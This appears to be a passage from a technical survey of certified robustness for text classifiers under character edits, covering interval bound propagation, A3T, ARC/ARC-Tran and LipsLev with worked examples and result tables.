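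In some tasks, almost every string has a single-character substitution that should change the answer. Wang and colleagues calculated the average edit distance from a string to the nearest string of the same length with the opposite label, for seven regular languages often used as tests. For the language containing only strings of 1s, the average grew from 2.51 at length 8 to 4.00 at length 14. For the two languages defined by remainders, one of which requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, it was 1.00 at every length they tried. A single edit between strings of equal length must be a substitution, so the exact radius in these two languages is 0 for practically every string.

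### When too much invariance is an error

Vision researchers faced the same problem with images, where no automaton gives the right answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways a classifier can fail within a given distance of an input. In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, a small change alters the classifier's answer but not the true label. In an invariance-based one, a small change alters the true label but not the classifier's answer. For "at least two a's", a classifier that rejects "canana" has the sensitivity fault, and one that accepts "bonona" has the invariance fault.

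Their argument depends on whether the distance fits the task. A distance is aligned with the true labels if every string with the same label as x is closer to x than every string with a different label. The Hamming distance fails this test when the label is whether a string has at least two a's. If x is "banana", then "cabala" has the same label, with three a's, but is at distance 3, while "bonona" has a different label, with one a, and is at distance 2. A budget of 1 or 2 therefore excludes "cabala", so the classifier may get it wrong without penalty. A budget of 3 includes "cabala" but also "bonona", which an invariant classifier must then get wrong.

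Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could label any input correctly by comparing it with a labelled example of each class. For counting tasks, we can still define such a distance as 0 when two strings have the same true label and 1 when they do not, but computing it requires the automaton. Robustness at any radius below 1 then means giving the same answer on all strings with the same true label, so a robust classifier that is right on one example of each class is correct on every string.

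The researchers tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. One model was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images when each pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered 100 images within that limit to make them resemble other digits and asked people to label the results. The model gave 96% of the altered images their original label, but its labels matched the people's on only 63%. On 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand, its labels matched the people's on 12%. The proof was sound, but the label the model kept was often no longer correct.

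A model with this fault can do well on a test set that lacks the inputs that would expose it. Suppose that every test string for "at least two a's" has either no a's or at least five. A classifier that checks for "at least three" gets all of them right. It is also invariant at δ = 2 on every one, because after two substitutions a string that had no a's has at most two, and a string that had at least five still has at least three. Its verified accuracy at δ = 2 is therefore 100%, but it is wrong on every string with exactly two a's.

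The MNIST results may not generalize, since all the experiments use one simple dataset. Tramèr and colleagues defend this choice on the ground that strong robustness was not yet attainable on any other vision task. The limit of 0.4 is also very generous, so one could blame the limit rather than the idea of invariance. They reply that training for robustness within much smaller limits, even below 0.1, already made models more prone to the invariance fault than an undefended model. The undefended model agreed with people on only 51% of the images whose label had changed at 0.4, but every robust model in the comparison did worse. Training on rotated and shifted images reduced the fault without removing it.

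A further objection is that robust training seems to have the opposite effect inside a network. Other researchers had found that in robust models, images with different true labels rarely have similar internal representations. Tramèr and colleagues answer that their claim concerns only the final label. The reply is fair, but it means that the fault they describe need not come from the network losing the relevant information.

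The word "fundamental" in their title needs a qualification for counting tasks. The automaton has neither fault, so a classifier can avoid both. The trade-off comes from requiring invariance within the same fixed budget for every string, using a distance that ignores the task. There may be little alternative for images, because nobody can calculate the distance to the nearest image of another digit, but the equivalent calculation for letter counts takes only a few hundred steps.

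### Which property to verify

One remedy is to keep invariance but cap the budget δ at each string's exact radius. A verifier built for invariance then works without modification, and the test never penalises a correct classifier. But it leaves out the strings where the right answer changes, which are the ones that show whether a network counts at all. The classifier that checks for "at least three" also passes this test on the test set whose strings contain either no a's or at least five. For parity, the exact radius is 0 at every string, so the test checks only the original strings and verified accuracy equals nominal accuracy.

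Agreement throughout the ball is the better specification for a counting task. It implies invariance up to the exact radius or δ, whichever is smaller, and also covers any strings in the ball beyond the exact radius. The classifier that checks for "at least three" fails this specification at δ = 2 on any test string with no a's, since two substitutions can produce a string with exactly two. The program that always answers "odd" fails at δ = 1 on every test string. A perfect classifier scores 100% at any δ, so any shortfall comes from either the network's errors or the verifier's failure to find a proof.

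Some evidence suggests that strings near a change of label are also the hard ones. Butoi and colleagues found that, for two regular languages, a transformer did worst at rejecting strings one or two edits away from an acceptable one, even though its training data contained many of them. They also note that transformers struggle with parity in particular, where every string is that close to a change of label.

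To prove agreement, the verifier needs the true label of every string in the ball and must prove a different claim for each label. Around "banana" at δ = 2, it has to show that the network answers "at least two" on 7,651 strings and "fewer than two" on the other 1,875. For parity at δ = 1, it has to show that the network answers "odd" on 73 strings and "even" on 78. The automaton can sort the strings by label, but the two groups lie close together. In the parity case, "banana" is one letter away from all 78 "even" strings. A method that encloses the whole ball in one region and bounds the scores over all of it cannot prove agreement in these cases, however tight its bounds are, because no single label is correct for every string.

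## Proving robustness with interval bounds

For "at least two a's", a single positive lower bound on the margin can prove that a network is right on every string within δ = 1 of "banana". Huang and colleagues calculate this bound with interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes lower and upper limits for each unit, layer by layer. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) set out the technique for images. The new problem for text was how to describe the set of misspelt inputs.

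### Intervals through a layer

Suppose that each input to a layer lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Together these limits define a box, with centre μ = (l + u)/2 and radius r = (u − l)/2 in each direction. An affine layer computes Wx + b, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Convolutional and fully connected layers both do this before their activation function. The outputs of the layer lie in a new box with

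μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|·r

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry made positive. The absolute value is needed because an input with a negative weight widens the range of the output as much as one with a positive weight. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′.

ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so it is enough to apply it to the two limits:

l′ = max(0, l) and u′ = max(0, u)

The same works for any other increasing activation function. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

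Suppose the first layer of a network for "at least two a's" has a single unit, c, which counts the a's by adding up the six one-hot entries that mark an "a". The margin of "at least two" over "fewer than two" is c − 1.5, which is 1.5 for "banana", where c is 3.

A box that contains every variant of "banana" at δ = 1 must let each of those six entries be 0 or 1, because the adversary may choose any position. Each entry then has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5, so μ′ = 3 and r′ = 3, and c ranges from 0 to 6. The lower bound on the margin is −1.5, so the proof fails. The interval arithmetic is exact here, but the bound is loose because the box also contains strings such as "bonono" and "aaaaaa", which are three substitutions away from "banana". Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out more generally that if any character may replace any other, the box around a text contains every text of the same length.

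### A simplex for the budget

Huang and colleagues start from the strings with exactly one substitution, of which "banana" has 150. Joining a string's character vectors end to end gives a point in embedding space. The points for these strings and the original are the corners of their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. Huang and colleagues call this region a simplex.

A weighted sum takes its smallest and largest values over such a region at corners, so the limits for a unit of the first layer are its smallest and largest values on the 151 strings. Replacing an "a" gives c = 2, putting an "a" in place of another letter gives c = 4, and the other substitutions leave c = 3. So c ranges from 2 to 4 and the margin from 0.5 to 2.5, which proves "at least two" for the whole ball. If a ReLU follows the weighted sum, applying it to these limits gives the limits of its output, because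 a ReLU preserves the order of the values.

For larger budgets, listing every string would be as slow as an exhaustive search. Instead, the method keeps the same corners and moves each of them δ times as far from the original. If x is the original text and p is a text with one substitution, the new corner is

x + δ·(p − x)

The enlarged simplex contains every string within the budget. For example, "bonona" differs from "banana" by two substitutions and lies halfway between the corner that doubles the first change and the corner that doubles the second. A string with k substitutions is a weighted average of k corners, each with weight 1/δ, and the original, with weight 1 − k/δ. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni prove this for any non-overlapping edits that preserve length.

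The new corners do not correspond to strings. For example, doubling the change from "banana" to "bonana" puts −1 in the entry for "a" at the second position and 2 in the entry for "o". These corners can make the bounds too wide. At δ = 2, c ranges from 1 to 5 on the simplex, which is the true range, and the proof correctly fails because "bonona" has only one "a". At δ = 4, c ranges from −1 to 7, although a six-letter string can only have between zero and six a's.

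The enlargement in effect lets the adversary make the most damaging substitution δ times. Suppose one substitution lowers a unit by 1 and substitutions at other positions lower it by at most 0.1 each. Two substitutions can then lower the unit by at most 1.1, but the enlarged simplex allows a drop of 2.

### What later layers lose

After the first layer, the method goes back to boxes, which give the range of each unit but not which values can occur together. A network can compute the same count as before by marking each "a" with a separate unit in its first layer and adding up the six units in its second. At δ = 1, a single substitution can switch any one of the six units on or off, so each has the range 0 to 1. Adding these ranges gives 0 to 6 for the sum, which again loses the budget of one substitution.

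This matters for convolutional networks, which compute a value at each position and then pool the values. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the limits after pooling. This is safe at δ = 1, because the corners of the simplex are the actual strings. Larger budgets would need a further argument, because a ReLU comes before the pooling. Suppose two units each have the value 1, and two different substitutions each lower one of them by 1. At δ = 2, each enlarged corner has one unit at −1, which ReLU turns into 0, and the other still at 1. The sum is therefore 1 at both corners, but making both substitutions lowers it to 0. In their published formulas, however, Huang and colleagues compute the limits directly after the first layer and its activation function, where the argument about corners holds for every budget.

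Even a network that counts correctly in its first layer can defeat the proof later on. Replace the margin c − 1.5 with

3·ReLU(c − 1) − 3·ReLU(c − 2) − 1.5

For any string, this is 1.5 if c is at least 2 and −1.5 otherwise. The new network gives the same answers as the old one, and at δ = 1 its margin is 1.5 on every string around "banana". But when c ranges from 2 to 4, the first ReLU ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2. The lower bound combines the smallest value of the first with the largest value of the second, which gives 3 − 6 − 1.5 = −4.5. No string can reach this bound, because the first value requires two a's and the second requires four.

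*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) quantifies this loss exactly for networks without activation functions. For two layers, W₁ followed by W₂, the true radius of the output is |W₂W₁|·r, whereas IBP gives |W₂|·|W₁|·r. The IBP radius can be larger because IBP takes the absolute value of each matrix before multiplying them, so positive and negative effects cannot cancel. For networks with random initial weights, the ratio of the true radius to the IBP radius falls polynomially with the width of the layers and exponentially with their number. Mao and colleagues also give a small ReLU example in which the wrong label's score always stays at least 0.3 below the right one's, but the IBP bound puts it 0.6 above.

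Gowal and colleagues avoid some of the loss of precision by merging the last layer with the property to be proved. Suppose the last layer of the counting network computes the scores 2c for "at least two" and c + 1.5 for "fewer than two". With c between 2 and 4, the first score is at least 4 and the second at most 5.5, so bounding them separately guarantees only a margin of at least −1.5. Subtracting the second formula from the first before bounding gives c − 1.5, which is at least 0.5.

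### Training a network for the bound

On networks with ordinary training, Huang and colleagues found the bounds too loose to verify most texts. Their remedy was to include the bound in the training objective. For each training text they compute a set of worst-case scores, ẑ, in which the true label y has its lower limit and every other label has its upper limit. The loss that training minimises is

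L = κ·ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(ẑ, y)

Here z stands for the scores on the original text and ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the true label scores far above the others. The weight κ starts at 1, which gives ordinary training, and falls linearly to 0.25. Gowal and colleagues found that training with the bound is unstable without a gradual schedule. In their schedule for images, κ falls to 0.5 while the permitted change in each pixel grows from zero to its full size.

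The second term would make training strongly favour the counting network with margin c − 1.5 over the one with two ReLUs, although the two agree on every string. Both have a margin of 1.5 on "banana", so the ordinary loss is 0.20 for each. At δ = 1, the first network has a lower bound of 0.5 and a worst-case loss of 0.47, while the second has a lower bound of −4.5 and a worst-case loss of 4.51. With κ at 0.25, the total losses are 0.41 and 3.43.

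In image classification, training with the crude interval bound has usually produced better results than training with more accurate bounds. For pixel changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, Gowal and colleagues used it to cut the verified error rate, the share of test images without a certificate, from 19.32% to 8.05%. They checked the finished networks with an exact solver, because a network trained for one kind of bound is often hard to verify with another. Mao and colleagues, following earlier work, attribute the poorer results of more accurate bounds to harder optimisation problems.

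IBP training lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and Mao and colleagues offer an explanation. In a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them through the middle layer have effects of the same sign. The network with two ReLUs violates this condition, since the count raises the margin along one path and lowers it along the other. The condition is very restrictive. In a network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the designer could freely choose the signs of only 199 of the 10,000 combined weights. In experiments on images, IBP training brought networks close to meeting this condition but reduced their ordinary accuracy.

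A network can be robust without being that constrained. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for this kind of training on images, finds that carefully loosening the constraint is crucial for good certified accuracy, especially when the permitted changes are small. When the changes are large, loosening it badly can do harm.

For text, the bounds also depend on how far apart the embeddings of interchangeable symbols are. When Huang and colleagues used word embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms closer together, IBP could verify up to 33.2% more examples. Their character embeddings are learned during training, so verifiable training could shrink the simplex by moving the embeddings of neighbouring keys closer together. That might account for some of the lost accuracy, because a model that gave "i" and "o" the same vector could not distinguish "live" from "love".

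### Film reviews and news

Huang and colleagues ran their character-level experiments on two datasets. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) has 67,349 training sentences and 1,821 test sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. AG News has 120,000 training texts and 7,600 test texts on four topics. In their small networks, each character becomes a vector of 150 numbers, and one convolutional layer with 100 filters processes five characters at a time for reviews and ten for news. The output then passes through a ReLU, an average over positions and a linear layer, with two more fully connected layers in the news network. All the verifiable training used δ = 3.

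The table gives the accuracies at δ = 3 for reviews and δ = 2 for news.

| Dataset | Training | Nominal | Adversarial | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Verifiable | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| AG News | Original texts | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| AG News | Plus random misspellings | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| AG News | Plus misspellings found by HotFlip | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| AG News | Verifiable | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

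On reviews, verifiable training achieved an exhaustive accuracy of 73.1%, compared with 25.8% for the best network trained without it. Its nominal accuracy was 5.6 points lower than that of ordinary training. Nearly every sentence that the verifiable network classifies correctly is still classified correctly under every permitted misspelling.

The case for verifiable training is weaker on news, where adversarial training comes within 5.5 points of the verifiable network's exhaustive accuracy and has a nominal accuracy 2.9 points higher. Someone who does not need a proof might reasonably prefer adversarial training. The verifiable network's advantage is smaller still, at 76.5% against 74.6%, when the adversary can only replace words in film reviews with synonyms. Verifiable training seems to help most where the adversary has many options and an attack finds only some of them.

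Huang and colleagues report the fourth measure, verified accuracy, only in graphs. They describe it as very close to exhaustive accuracy for the verifiable news network and comparable for the review network. It is much lower for networks trained in other ways, even those that exhaustive search shows to be fairly robust. The verifier also certified a sizeable number of reviews at budgets of 4 to 6, where no exhaustive search was available to check its results.

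Huang and colleagues say that verification takes two passes through the network for any budget δ. Abad Rocamora and colleagues object that the early layers still have to process every possible one-character substitution, which can take tens of thousands of passes for a long text and a large alphabet. The objection is correct but matters less in these experiments, because with one neighbour per character the longest news text has only 721 such substitutions, and that number does not grow with δ.

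### A3T and other typing errors

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni handle deletions and insertions, which do not fit into a simplex, with a training method called A3T (augmented abstract adversarial training). For substitutions, A3T uses the simplex and interval bounds, an approach they call abstraction. For deletions, insertions and swaps of adjacent letters, it uses augmentation, which means searching for damaging examples and training on them.

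Suppose the adversary may delete one letter of "banana" and substitute another. A3T first searches the strings with up to one deletion and keeps the two that look most harmful, perhaps "banna" and "anana". The search can use HotFlip or try every string. A3T then builds a simplex of substitutions around each of the two strings and trains on the larger of the two worst-case losses. This loss may be higher or lower than the true worst case, because abstraction overestimates the damage while the search may miss the worst deletion.

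Zhang and colleagues tested character-level networks on both datasets. On SST, the adversary could make one substitution and one other edit anywhere in the sentence. On AG News, it could make up to two of each, but only within the first 30 or 35 characters, because exhaustive evaluation would otherwise have taken too long. The table shows exhaustive accuracy.

| Dataset and edits | Ordinary training | HotFlip augmentation | A3T with HotFlip | A3T with full search |
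|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, swaps and substitutions | 60.1% | 84.9% | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| AG News, deletions and substitutions | 62.5% | 82.7% | 85.7% | 86.2% |
| AG News, insertions and substitutions | 59.0% | 82.6% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| SST, swaps and substitutions | 23.0% | 34.8% | 35.2% | 48.7% |
| SST, deletions and substitutions | 25.8% | 38.0% | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| SST, insertions and substitutions | 24.4% | 33.4% | 44.7% | 55.2% |

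A3T with full search is best in every row, though its lead over HotFlip augmentation on news is only two to four points. On reviews the lead is 7 to 22 points, but nominal accuracy falls from 77.0% to between 70.2% and 72.5%. Search quality matters a great deal on reviews, where A3T using HotFlip search did worse on deletions than HotFlip augmentation alone.

Swaps, like substitutions, keep the length of the text, so Zhang and colleagues could also try abstraction alone on the two combined. The simplex then has to be enlarged by the sum of the two budgets, so a budget of one swap and one substitution also admits two substitutions. On news, this gave an exhaustive accuracy of 86.9%, as good as A3T. On reviews it gave 47.0%, close to the 48.7% for A3T with full search and well above the 35.2% for A3T with HotFlip, although the paper calls it much lower than both. The real advantage of A3T on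 reviews is in nominal accuracy, which fell to 58.8% with abstraction alone but was 70.2% or 73.6% with A3T.

A3T does not produce certificates, so a user has to try every permitted variant of a new text to find out whether deletions can change the answer.

### What the certificates cover and what came next

An IBP certificate applies to one network, one text and one table of permitted replacements. In Huang and colleagues' example sentence, the third letter of "seen" can only be replaced with "r", so a certificate for that sentence would cover "sern" but not "sewn", even though "w" is also next to "e" on the keyboard.

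The networks were shallow because the bounds get looser with every layer, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Their method also needs a first layer that computes weighted sums, possibly followed by an increasing activation function. Convolutional networks have such a layer, but Zhang and colleagues give this requirement as the reason A3T does not extend to recurrent networks. Using shallow networks was not much of a handicap on news topics, where ordinary training gave 89.5% accuracy, against 87.18% for the earlier character-level network that Huang and colleagues cite. The restriction to few layers would be a severe handicap for the large transformers that now do most text classification.

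Later researchers kept interval bounds where they could and replaced them for larger models. At about the same time as Huang and colleagues, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, derived interval rules for recurrent networks and attention. They used a separate box for each word and did not limit the number of replacements. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) restored that limit in its definition of robustness, but plain IBP could not use it in recurrent networks and transformers, so the final stage of training in effect allowed unlimited substitutions.

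*SAFER* (2020) averages a classifier's answers over many randomly altered copies of a text instead of bounding the layers. This makes certificates possible for BERT, a large pretrained transformer, but they hold only with high probability. *CluCERT* uses a similar method for large language models. Abad Rocamora and colleagues stayed with convolutional networks but replaced the intervals with a limit on how much one edit can change the margin. *S-GBT* (2026) also replaces intervals, using a limit on how much the network's gradients can vary when words change.

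## Certificates that track the budget or bound its effect

The enlarged simplex enforces the substitution budget only as far as the first layer. After that, the boxes allow changes at many positions at once, and the method cannot handle insertions or deletions. Other methods can track how much of the budget the adversary has used at each point in the string, bound how far a single edit can move the scores, or give the classifier only a small random part of the text, so that its input rarely includes the edits.

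### Recording the budget along the string

Two strings that begin the same way give a recurrent network the same hidden states until they differ. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) uses this in a method called ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification). An LSTM is a recurrent network with a second state vector, the cell state, which helps it retain information over long strings. Below, h stands for both vectors together.

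For substitutions alone, let H_i^k be the set of states the LSTM can be in after i characters if the adversary has replaced exactly k of them. H_0^0 contains only the zero vector, and the other sets follow from

H_i^k = { LSTM(x_i, h) : h in H_{i−1}^k } ∪ { LSTM(z, h) : z may replace x_i, h in H_{i−1}^{k−1} }

In the first part, the adversary leaves character i unchanged, and in the second, the adversary replaces it and uses one unit of the budget. After the last character, the sets for k = 0 to δ together contain exactly the final states of the strings in the ball.

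ARC's method is close to the algorithm for the exact radius, which finds the smallest number of substitutions needed to reach each state. ARC instead finds the states that can be reached with each number of substitutions. Replacing the LSTM with the automaton for "at least two a's" shows the similarity.

| After reading | States with no substitution | States with exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 0, 1 |
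| ba | 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| ban | 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| bana | 2 | 1, 2 |
| banan | 2 | 1, 2 |
| banana | 2 | 2 |

Every string within one substitution of "banana" ends in state 2, so the answer cannot change at δ = 1.

The automaton's sets never have more than three members. An LSTM's states are vectors, and almost every string leads to a different one, so for "banana" at δ = 3 the final sets may contain 322,026 vectors. Processing shared beginnings of strings only once saves work but does not reduce that number. ARC therefore replaces each set with the smallest box that contains it and runs the LSTM on boxes, using the interval rules that Jia and colleagues derived. In this example, that takes 33 LSTM steps, compared with 1,932,156 if the LSTM reads every string separately.

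The boxes still track the budget. Suppose the state of a recurrent network is the number of a's so far. At δ = 1, the recurrence gives a final count between 2 and 4, the true range, whereas a box around the whole input gave 0 to 6. At δ = 4, the recurrence gives 0 to 6, again the true range, whereas the enlarged simplex gave −1 to 7.

For edits that change the length, ARC tracks two positions, j in the original string and i in the altered one. An edit that turns s characters into t characters leads from (i − t, j − s) to (i, j) and uses one unit of the budget for that kind of edit. A deletion has s = 1 and t = 0, and doubling a letter has s = 1 and t = 2. With exactly one deletion from "ba", for example, the set at i = 1 and j = 2 contains the state after "a" and the state after "b". The edits made so far fix the difference between i and j, so the number of non-empty sets grows linearly with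 the length rather than quadratically.

The amount of computation grows faster with the number of kinds of edit, because ARC needs separate sets for every combination of budgets spent. Four kinds with a budget of three each give 4⁴ = 256 combinations at each position.

ARC could also be adapted to prove that a network agrees with the right answer where that answer changes within the ball. Zhang and colleagues merge all the final boxes because they want one label for the whole set of strings. A verifier could instead keep a separate box for each state of the automaton. For "banana" at δ = 2, the strings that end in state 2 have between two and five a's, and those that end in state 1 have exactly one. The margin c − 1.5 is positive throughout the first box and negative in the second. This proves the counting network correct on all 9,526 strings, including the 1,875 for which "at least two"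 would be wrong.

Boxes still lose the relations between units, and this loss can build up over the many steps needed to process a long string. *STR-Cert* (2024) found evidence of this in networks that read text in images. As the permitted change to the image grew, the share of certified answers fell more steeply for two models with LSTMs than for a transformer that predicts all the characters in parallel. The paper attributes this to the verifier unrolling an LSTM into a very deep network, which has more layers when the text is longer.

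Training can prevent some of the loss, at least on short strings. Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while the adversary could replace every word in between. The network had to retain the first word until the end, and it reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. However, the sequences had at most ten words, and training got stuck unless the first several passes through the data left out the certified objective. The task also suits invariance unusually well, because the words the adversary may change don't affect the right answer.

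### Attention as a recurrence

In a decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-3, each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions. The result at the last position still depends on all the earlier ones, so ARC's boxes can include texts that exceed the budget. Suppose the text is "A B", "a" may replace "A", "b" may replace "B", and the budget is one substitution. A box that stores the vectors for both positions must contain those for "a B" and "A b", so it also contains those for "a b", which has two substitutions.

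Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, solve this by rewriting attention so that each step needs only the result of the previous one. Let a_i be the relevance score of position i for the last position, and v_i the vector that position i contributes. Attention computes the average of the v_i with weights proportional to e^{a_i}. The same average can be built up one position at a time:

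f_i = f_{i−1} + σ(a_i − g_{i−1})·(v_i − f_{i−1})

g_i = log(e^{g_{i−1}} + e^{a_i})

Here f_i is the average over the first i positions, g_i is the logarithm of their total weight, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^{−t}) is the new position's share of the total. The recurrence starts with f_1 = v_1 and g_1 = a_1. If all the scores are equal and v_i is 1 for an "a" and 0 for any other letter, the averages for "banana" are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4, 2/5 and 3/6. The last is the proportion of a's that ordinary attention computes.

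ARC can then treat g and f as two recurrent layers. The resulting method, ARC-Tran, makes two further adjustments. First, a deletion moves every later character forward, so ARC-Tran adds a character's position vector only after determining its final position. Second, f_{i−1} appears twice in the formula, and interval arithmetic treats the two appearances as independent, which can make the computed range too wide. If f_{i−1} is between 0 and 1, v_i is 0 and the share is ½, the formula gives a range of −½ to 1, while the equivalent formula v_i + (f_{i−1} − v_i)·σ(g_{i−1} − a_i) gives the correct range of 0 to ½. In other cases the first formula gives the narrower range, so ARC-Tran computes both and keeps the overlap.

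Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on film reviews from SST. The adversary could duplicate up to two words and replace up to two with synonyms.

| Training | Nominal | Exhaustive | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.90% | 63.32% | 9.06% |
| Plus random edits | 80.51% | 67.33% | 8.95% |
| Plus edits found by HotFlip | 79.79% | 71.22% | 14.22% |
| ARC-Tran | 79.19% | 72.71% | 64.80% |

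ARC-Tran training gives exhaustive accuracy only 1.5 points higher than HotFlip training does, but certified accuracy more than four times as high, so its main effect is to make robustness provable. Compared with the 2021 LSTM results, the transformer has lower nominal accuracy but higher exhaustive and certified accuracy.

Unlike a modern language model, the prototype has only one attention layer and no layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in conventional transformers. Its recurrence must also process positions in order, so it loses the parallel computation that makes attention fast on graphics processors. The experiment concerned whole words and did not measure the effect of character substitutions.

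### How far one edit can move the scores

If no single edit can change the margin by more than G, then r edits can lower it by at most r·G, so a text with margin m keeps its label as long as r·G is less than m. Once G is known, one run of the network gives m, and the largest whole number below m/G is a certified radius.

G is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out the two rules that make the bound easy to compute. When one function follows another, their constants multiply, and when two functions are added, their constants add. Both rules give upper bounds that may be too large, but an overestimate only makes certificates weaker, not false. Luo and colleagues point out one such overestimate in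 earlier work, which gave the constant of the sigmoid function σ as 1 when it is ¼.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues apply the idea to convolutional text classifiers in a method called LipsLev. Their classifier embeds each character, passes the text through one or more convolutional layers with ReLUs, adds the results over all positions and computes the class scores from the sum. The bound for one substitution follows in four steps.

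1. The substitution changes the vector at one position by at most M(E), the largest distance between two character embeddings. (M(E) is larger if some embedding is longer than that, to allow for insertions.)
2. If a convolution has a window of q characters, the changed vector appears in q windows, once at each place within the window. Adding up the changes in all the windows gives at most M(K)·M(E), where M(K) = ‖K_1‖ + … + ‖K_q‖ is the total size of the weight matrices for the q places.
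3. A ReLU never makes a difference larger, and each further convolution multiplies the bound by its own M(K).
4. The sum over positions changes by no more than the total of the separate changes. The difference between the last-layer weights of the two labels, w_y and w_ŷ, gives the final factor.

The result is

G = ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖ · M(K⁽¹⁾) ··· M(K⁽ˡ⁾) · M(E)

for a network with l convolutional layers. If there are more than two labels, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii for the competing labels.

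For the counting network with margin c − 1.5, the method certifies the exact radius for "banana", which is 1. One substitution changes c by at most 1, so G is 1, and the margin for "banana" is 1.5. The network with margin 3·ReLU(c − 1) − 3·ReLU(c − 2) − 1.5 gives the same answers, but its margin jumps by 3 when c goes from 1 to 2. Even with the smallest valid G, which is 3, the certified radius for "banana" is 0, because 1.5/3 is less than 1. No single substitution in "banana" crosses the jump, but G must account for it because the bound has to hold for all strings.

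### Insertions and deletions

Abad Rocamora and colleagues state their theorem for the Levenshtein distance. The four steps above are valid for substitutions, but a small example shows that the theorem is false for insertions and deletions.

Suppose a network has one filter, ten characters wide, that subtracts the embedding of the last character in the window from that of the first. The embedding of "a" is ½, the embedding of "b" is −½, and the last layer outputs the sum unchanged. M(K) is then 2, M(E) is 1 and G is 2. In the string "ab" repeated ten times, characters nine places apart are always different, and the score is 10, counting the windows that overlap the ends of the string. Inserting an extra "a" after the eleventh character moves every later character back by one place, so the first and last characters are now the same in nearly all the windows that span the insertion. The score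 falls to 6, a change of 4 from a single edit, although the theorem allows a change of at most 2.

This can produce a false certificate. If the last layer also subtracts a constant of 7, the margin is 3 for the original string and −1 after the insertion. The subtraction doesn't change the difference between the two margins. The rule certifies the original string at distance 1, since 3/2 rounds down to 1, but one insertion changes the label.

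The error is in the step for convolutions. To compare two strings of different lengths, the proof lines up their characters and leaves a gap where one string has an extra character. It chooses the best place for the gap separately for each position in the window, but the whole window must use the same gap. A sound bound for insertions would have to account for every window that spans the gap. One-character windows cannot span it, so the certificate for the counting network above also holds for insertions and deletions.

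### LipsLev's results

Ordinary training produces networks that are far too sensitive for this method. On SST, G was between 129 and 2,850, depending on how Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured the size of vectors, and they could not verify any text. Adding a penalty for a large G to the training objective did not help much. With a strong penalty, one network reached a verified accuracy of 55.7%, but only because it gave nearly every review the same label, which is enough to score 55.7% on this dataset. Dividing each layer's output by that layer's constant during training worked better, and it keeps G at 1 or below.

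The table gives results on AG News for networks trained this way, with ordinary Euclidean lengths. Nominal accuracy was 74.80%. The attack is Charmer, from earlier work by some of the same researchers.

| Method | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 62.20% | 46.47% | 7.32 |
| Exhaustive search | 62.07% | out of time | 29.12 |
| Interval bounds | 29.10% | not applicable | 31.54 |
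| LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% | 0.0097 |

The theorem fails for insertions and deletions, so the LipsLev figures are established only for substitutions. They hold at δ = 1 and δ = 2 against an adversary who may use any character in the alphabet. The exhaustive search covers all three kinds of edit at distance 1. Its 62.07% is above LipsLev's 38.80%, as it should be, but comparing totals cannot show that every individual certificate was correct.

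Training networks for the LipsLev bound greatly reduces their nominal accuracy. Verifiable training with interval bounds gave much higher nominal accuracy on AG News, but it only covered substitutions with one neighbouring key per letter. Here the largest set of variants at distance 1 has 85,686 texts, which makes training with interval bounds impractical. The networks in the comparison were therefore trained for the LipsLev bound, which somewhat favours LipsLev. Even so, interval bounds did better on two of the four datasets. With the best training for each method, they verified 33.94% of SST reviews at distance 1, against 18.69% for LipsLev, and 61.50% against 31.37% on IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews. But they have little practical benefit here, because exhaustive search gives the exact answer in the same time or less.

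LipsLev works best on long texts. On a dataset of fake and genuine news articles, it verified 75.33% at distance 2, close to the 79.33% that withstood the attack, though only 50 articles were used. On AG News, the texts it verified at distance 1 averaged 259 characters and the others 228. Exhaustive search shows the same pattern, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a longer text. The network's design probably contributes too. It adds up evidence over all positions, so a longer text can build up a larger margin, while the limit on the effect of one edit stays the same.

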